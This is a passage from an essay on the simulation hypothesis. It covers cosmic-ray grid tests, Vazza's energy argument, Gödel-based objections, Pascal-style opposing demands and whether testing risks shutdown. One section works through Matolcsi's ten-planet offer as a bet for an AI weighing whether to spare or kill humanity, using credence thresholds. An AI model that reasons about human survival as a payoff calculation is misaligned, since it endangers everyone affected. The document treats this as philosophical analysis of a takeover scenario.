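The grid spacing also sets a maximum energy for particles, and a finer grid has a higher maximum. Cosmic rays reach about 10^20 electronvolts, so the three physicists concluded that the spacing could be no more than about 10^-27 metres. If it were close to that limit, the most energetic rays would arrive unevenly from different parts of the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. A much finer grid would leave no visible pattern, because protons with higher energies lose energy in collisions with the background radiation that fills space.

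The test excludes only fairly coarse grids, because its limit of 10^-27 metres is still about 60 million times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect our present theories of space to fail. Beane and colleagues also assume that the simulators used a crude method, without corrections that physicists routinely make today. They admit that probably only the very earliest simulations of a universe would be so crude, and that corrections would mask most traces of a grid. They still think detection is possible in principle, because a simulator with finite resources cannot reduce the grid spacing to zero. But a simulator who generated only what people experience might not need a grid at all.

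A positive result would also be ambiguous, because space might be grainy in base reality too. A cubic pattern in the cosmic rays would support the simulation hypothesis only to the extent that it looked more like a programmer's shortcut than a law of nature.

Schwarz thinks we already have some evidence against living in a simulation, because our experience is rich and coherent, while most programs that could generate a simulated world would produce something poorer and more chaotic. Simulators might choose programs that produce coherent experiences, but Schwarz asks why we should assume that anybody is running the programs. That is a fair question about simulations in general, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, whose ancestor simulations have makers who want them to resemble real history.

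Searches for alien technology have a weakness similar to the grid test's, since they can find only conspicuous civilisations. No existing survey could find a dormant 30-gram probe on an asteroid. If a search with a 1% chance of detecting an existing probe finds nothing, someone who thought the probe 5% likely to exist should lower that probability only to 4.95%. Finding an artefact would change our credences enormously, although it might show only that somebody was here long ago.

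Official reviews of unexplained objects in the sky have given little support to the idea of hidden watchers. In November 2024 the US Defense Department's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office reported on 757 new sightings. It attributed many to objects such as balloons, birds and drones, set aside 444 for lack of data and thought 21 deserved further analysis. It had found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology. In 2023 an independent panel set up by NASA also found no evidence of extraterrestrial origins, and asked for better data. We should expect some sightings to remain unexplained even if nobody is watching, because pilots and instruments often record too little to identify an object. And if a watcher could cross the Galaxy and wanted to hide, pilots would probably not see it repeatedly.

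Discoveries about other subjects may be more useful, because they would not depend on an outside power making a mistake. If astronomers found that life had begun independently on Mars, they would have reason to think that life was common, which would make watchers more likely. If our descendants became able to simulate their ancestors but lost interest, they would have some reason to think that other civilisations had lost interest too.

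### The energy needed to simulate a planet

Some physicists claim we can rule out the simulation hypothesis without looking for traces. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that no universe with our physics could contain enough energy or computing power to simulate ours. He takes the most information a region can hold, using the limit Baxter applied to false skies, and calculates the least energy needed to record it at the temperature of the background radiation.

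| What the simulation contains | Information (bits) | Energy to record it once |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe, down to the Planck length | 3.5 × 10^124 | About 3 × 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth, down to the Planck length | 9.8 × 10^74 | Roughly the mass of a cluster of several hundred thousand stars, converted into energy |
| Earth, down to about 10^-23 metres | 1.65 × 10^51 | About two minutes of the Sun's output |

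The last case is the most interesting because the energy it requires seems obtainable. Vazza chose 10^-23 metres because it is the wavelength of the most energetic neutrino yet detected. Neutrinos are particles that can pass through Earth, so he thinks a simulation needs that level of detail throughout the planet.

The difficulty is running such a simulation. Light crosses 10^-23 metres in about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, so Vazza assumes the program must update every bit more than 10^31 times for each simulated second. Even a black hole working as a computer, which he takes to be the fastest kind possible, would need between about 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (He gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but this does not match his figure in seconds.) People in the simulation wouldn't notice the slowness, but a simulated century would take at least 4 × 10^15 years,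 about 300,000 times the age of the universe.

These calculations assume that the simulator follows every neutrino through the planet. But people observe only flashes of light in a detector, and a simulator could invent those. Vazza accepts in a footnote that a simulator could give astronomers false data about the rest of the universe with a modest amount of extra computing. It is hard to see why false data from a neutrino detector would be much harder to produce.

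The saving in computation would be huge, since Vazza's detailed Earth needs about 4 × 10^82 updates for each simulated second, while Bostrom's highest estimate for all the human thought in history was 10^36 operations. Vazza's figures are also based on the most information a region could hold, which may be far more than is needed to describe what happens there. He notes that about 4 × 10^16 bits are enough to describe statistically how the largest structures of galaxies and gas formed, but argues that a simulation without errors needs much more. Bostrom's simulators can tolerate errors, though, because they can correct any that people notice.

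In the published version of the paper, Vazza accepts that his argument does not apply to a simulation of one person's brain. He thinks it does apply to a world shared by many people, because they compare experiences and carry out experiments, so the simulator would soon need a consistent model of the whole Earth. Chalmers's example of the long video call supports part of this, since the simulator would have to simulate everyone people talk to in any depth. But to keep the world consistent, the simulator would need a record of what people have observed, not of every particle in Earth's core.

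The argument also depends on the simulator's physics. Vazza tested this by generating a million imaginary universes in which constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity varied by many powers of ten. In some of them, the less detailed Earth could run in real time on what he considered a reasonable amount of power. He compared us to conscious characters in the video game *Pac-Man*, who would measure energy in "Power Pellets" and could never guess that our world has gravity or a third dimension.

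Vazza makes a good case that nobody with our physics could simulate Earth in complete detail, but does not show that nobody could simulate us. One reply is that base reality has different physics, but this undermines Bostrom's estimate of how many simulations a civilisation could run, which also relies on our physics. Birch had already objected that simulated people could not trust that estimate. Another reply is that simulators leave out most of the detail. This fits Bostrom's argument, because he assumed it from the beginning. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* similarly objects that Vazza does not address Bostrom's basic premise.

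### Truths that no program can prove

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible. If they are right, no amount of energy would be enough to simulate our universe.

The four physicists rely mainly on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. If a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and simple enough for a computer to list, some true statements cannot be proved from it. The physicists suppose that a final theory of physics would be a set of axioms like this, so it would leave some physical truths unprovable. They also cite proofs that no algorithm can answer certain general questions about physical systems, such as whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. They propose that such truths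 are settled by something in nature that no algorithm can reproduce. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would have to leave this part of nature out.

Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that a computer can follow a rule even if nobody can prove everything about the results. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. There is no general method for working out whether any starting pattern will eventually settle down, yet an ordinary laptop can run the game one step at a time. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature's step from one moment to the next requires solving an unsolvable problem.

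Redden wrote his comment as a personal project, but his point seems right. The proofs about quantum materials give little support to the opposing view because they concern infinitely large samples. For any finite sample, a computer could in principle calculate the spectral gap as precisely as anyone wanted.

Faizal and colleagues rely on the claim that nature contains something no algorithm can reproduce. They support it with an argument by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no computer could prove. Most logicians reject this argument, because we could recognise those truths only if we already knew that our own reasoning was consistent.

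It is also hard to see what observation could support the claim. People have made a finite number of measurements, each with limited precision, and a program can reproduce any finite list of results, if only by storing them. So even if no algorithm could compute the laws of nature, a simulator could imitate every result that anyone had ever checked. A simulator whose own physics went beyond algorithms might be able to do more. This argument therefore depends, like Vazza's, on how much the simulator has to reproduce and what physics its computers use.

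Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, starts from roughly the opposite assumption, the physical Church–Turing thesis that a computer could in principle calculate whatever a physical system does. He combines it with a theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can contain and use a complete description of itself, as a program that prints its own text does. Wolpert uses the two to prove that we might be living in a simulation, and even that we ourselves might operate the computer running it.

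Wolpert's proof is surprising because it suggests that a simulator need not live in a larger world outside the simulation. But it shows only that this idea is consistent with his assumptions, not that it is probable. The theory he uses describes ideal computers with unlimited memory and time, so the proof does not answer Vazza's objection about energy. Wolpert and Faizal can both be right about the mathematics they use. They disagree about whether nature does anything a computer could not, and mathematics alone can't settle that.

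### When powers want opposite things

Even if we became confident that we were living in a simulation, we would not know how to please the simulators. The philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God has a similar problem. He argued in the seventeenth century that belief is a good bet because it requires little and may bring eternal happiness. Critics replied that the same reasoning supports incompatible religions. There might even be a god who rewards honest doubters and punishes anyone who believes for the sake of a reward.

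Matolcsi's ten-planet offer has the same weakness. If nobody makes a competing offer, an AI that values all planets equally should spare humans when its credence that it is in a simulation run by people who will pay is above 1/11. But other simulators might pay ten planets to an AI that does *not* spare humans. Let p now be the AI's credence that it is in any simulation in which it might be paid, a the share of these simulators who pay for sparing humans, and b the share who pay for the opposite. The AI expects p × a × 10 planets if it spares humans. If it refuses, it expects p × b × 10 planets, plus Earth if it is in base reality. It should therefore spare humans only if

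p × (a − b) × 10 > 1 − p.

| Simulators who pay for sparing (a) | Simulators who pay for the opposite (b) | Credence the AI needs (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9% |
| 75% | 25% | 17% |
| 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 50.5% | 49.5% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | No credence is high enough |

An AI that was 90% confident of being in such a simulation should still refuse if the shares were 50.5% and 49.5%, because the threshold would be 91%. Larger rewards on both sides lower the threshold as long as a is larger than b, but not by much when the shares are this close. If both groups offered 20 planets, it would fall to about 83%. If the first group offers R planets and the second offers S, sparing humans can be worthwhile only if a × R is larger than b × S.

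Pascal's version is harder to defend because his reward is infinite. A one-in-a-million chance of infinite happiness has the same expected value as a 90% chance of it, so comparing expected values gives us no reason to prefer the more probable god. Some defenders of the wager add a separate rule that we should choose the more probable reward. Ten planets is a finite reward, so it does matter which kind of simulator is more common.

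Being able to imagine an opposite demand is not a reason to think it equally likely. A waiter can imagine a customer who tips for rudeness, but he would be foolish to conclude that politeness makes no difference, because he knows that more customers tip for politeness. We need similar knowledge about outside powers to judge which demands are more likely.

We sometimes have reason to think one kind of simulator is more likely than another. The simulators in Matolcsi's scheme are people who kept control of their AI and care about those who did not, so they have an obvious motive to reward an AI for sparing humans. It is much harder to think of anyone who would give up ten planets to have humans killed. So simulators who reward sparing humans are probably more likely than simulators who reward killing them, although nobody can say by how much.

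We may also be able to guess some of what almost any power would want. For example, a simulator with limited computing power has a reason to dislike inhabitants who use a lot of it, and a power that makes bargains has a reason to prefer partners who keep them.

But often we know nothing that would favour one possibility over its opposite. One watcher might confine civilisations that expand early because they seem aggressive, while another might confine those that wait because it wants allies who will help to settle the Galaxy before a rival does. Bostrom also found considerations on both sides when he discussed whether a cosmic host would want us to build superintelligence soon. In such cases, the mere possibility of a reward gives us almost no guidance.

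### Tiny credences and unknown effects

The ten-planet offer needs a credence of at least 9%, but some arguments for acting rely on far smaller ones. In a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a man's wallet and promises something enormous in return. Suppose she claims to be a simulator who will create 10^58 happy lives. If the man's credence that she is telling the truth is 10^-30, handing over the wallet produces 10^28 lives in expectation. If it is 10^-60, the expected number is 0.01. Nobody knows how to tell which credence is right.

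One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, perhaps one in a trillion. But small risks can add up to a large one. If a trillion people each take an independent one-in-a-trillion risk of destroying the world, the chance of disaster is about 63%. Another response is to cap how good any outcome can be, so that 10^58 lives are not vastly better than ten billion. This answers the mugger's argument, but it also weakens the usual reason for thinking that the far future matters astronomically more than the present.

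Another simulator could reward the man for *keeping* his wallet, but with stakes this large, the opposed demands would cancel only if their probabilities were almost exactly equal. A difference of 10^-40 would still leave 10^18 expected lives on one side. Anyone who relies on cancellation needs to explain why the probabilities would match so closely.

Cluelessness means having no grounds for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a mild form from a more serious one. In the mild form, a woman who helps an old man across the road slightly changes the timing of traffic, which may eventually affect who is born centuries from now. She has no particular reason to expect these effects to be good or bad, so she can reasonably ignore them. In the more serious form, someone has definite reasons on both sides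 and no idea how to weigh them. The serious form better describes our position when we wonder what a simulator would think of our expansion into space.

The formula for sparing humans shows the problem. An AI with a p of 50% should spare humans if a is more than 10 percentage points larger than b. If its honest estimates of the difference range from −20 to +40 points, it can't determine whether to spare them. Raising both kinds of payment to 11 planets lowers the threshold to about 9 points, which is still within that range. The two options are therefore not exactly equal, since a small improvement like this would then decide between them.

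In a 2025 series of essays, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that many possible consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, or only in the vaguest outline. He concludes that we can't honestly express our beliefs as precise probabilities. If we use ranges instead, he argues, the results for most acts are too indeterminate for someone who cares impartially about everyone to work out which act is better. An outside power might care about something we have no concept of, and our calculations would then leave it out.

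The objection that we have to do something, and that a poor guess is better than none, holds if our guesses are at least slightly better than chance. Election forecasters can check this because they find out when they are wrong, but nobody has ever received feedback on a guess about what simulators want. DiGiovanni's argument therefore seems strong about the wishes of unknown powers. It is weaker about other civilisations' territory, where astronomers can measure some of the inputs.

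### Whether it is dangerous to look

Greene (2020), in *The termination risks of simulation science*, argues that experiments to test whether we live in a simulation could get it switched off, just as creating ancestor simulations could. Simulators might run a history like ours to find out how their own could have gone. If the people inside discovered they were simulated and changed their behaviour, the simulation would no longer serve that purpose. An experiment that found nothing would teach us very little. Greene provisionally concludes that we should not run such experiments.

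Even a small risk of this kind would be serious. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the simulation, and exposure would lead to a shutdown one time in ten. The risk of a shutdown is then one in ten million. In a world of eight billion people, that amounts to 800 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

It is doubtful that discovering we are in a simulation would make the simulators more likely to shut it down. They may suspect that they are in a simulation themselves. If there are n worlds, each simulating the next, and we are equally likely to be in any of the simulated ones, the chance that our simulators live in base reality is 1/(n − 1). That is one half if there are three worlds and one in nine if there are ten. Simulators unsure about their own world would be interested in what happens to a society that discovers it is in a simulation, and they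 might even lose interest in one that never investigated.

Discovering that we live in a simulation might also change very little. People would still have to go to work, treat diseases and deal with the climate, and many already believe that somebody created their world. Scientists in base reality could also wrongly conclude that they were in a simulation, so simulators who cared only about base reality might want to see how a society reacts to that belief. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) adds that most civilisations probably wonder about simulations at some point, so simulators could hardly end every simulation in which people did so.

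Our survival so far is little reassurance that discussing the hypothesis is safe, because we would not be here to notice if the simulators had switched us off. But caution does not clearly favour avoiding the experiments. If some simulators might end worlds that run them and others might end worlds that don't, a rule against taking any chance of catastrophe forbids both choices. Greene's argument requires the first kind of simulator to be more likely than the second, which may be true, but there is very little evidence for it. The grid test would probably not expose a competent simulator anyway.

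### How to act without an answer

The simplest policy is to ignore outside powers. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a meeting on computation and fundamental physics where the question of whether we live in a simulation barely came up. He wasn't surprised, since there were "so many more fruitful things to ask". That seems sensible for a physicist choosing a research topic.

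Ignoring such a hypothesis is also a reasonable way to make decisions when opposed demands roughly cancel and the stakes are not extreme. But this is not always neutral. Someone who leaves simulations out when comparing the near and far future is in effect setting F, the share of future experience in simulations of our period, to zero in Tomasik's formula. Zero is the lowest possible value of F, and it favours the far future as much as possible.

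Another policy is to act as if we are in whatever situation makes our choices matter most. If our world will end tonight whatever we do, we lose nothing in the long term by planning for the case where it continues. This reasoning works well for hypotheses under which all our options are equally good, since they can't affect which option is best. It works less well for a short simulation in which we could still help people today, because preparing for a future that may never come takes time and resources we could use to help them.

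The policy also favours extravagant stories. It would require the victim to take the mugger seriously, because his choice would matter a great deal if the mugger's story were true. People also disagree about where their choices matter most, partly because they disagree about whether to count their simulated copies' choices as their own.

A more cautious policy is to avoid irreversible steps, such as committing an AI permanently to one set of values or sending self-copying probes to every galaxy, until we understand more. This requires fewer guesses about what outside powers want, but waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of learning something useful is high enough. Suppose a million-year delay loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, as Ord estimates, and we might learn something that would make our use of the rest 10% better. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of learning it is above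 about 0.2%. The expected loss could be much larger if other civilisations were approaching or if the delay might become permanent. With a loss of 1%, the chance would have to be above about 10%.

We might never find evidence of a power that hides perfectly. But we could still discover how common life is, whether computers can be conscious or which decision theory is correct, and any of these would improve our guesses.

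Even an AI that can't tell what simulators would reward has some reason to spare humans for now, because it can change its mind later but may never be able to undo killing them all. Accepting Matolcsi's offer takes more than waiting, because the AI has to bind itself for at least a billion years before it investigates whether it is in a simulation. An AI that wanted to be able to change its mind might therefore spare humans for a while but still reject the offer.
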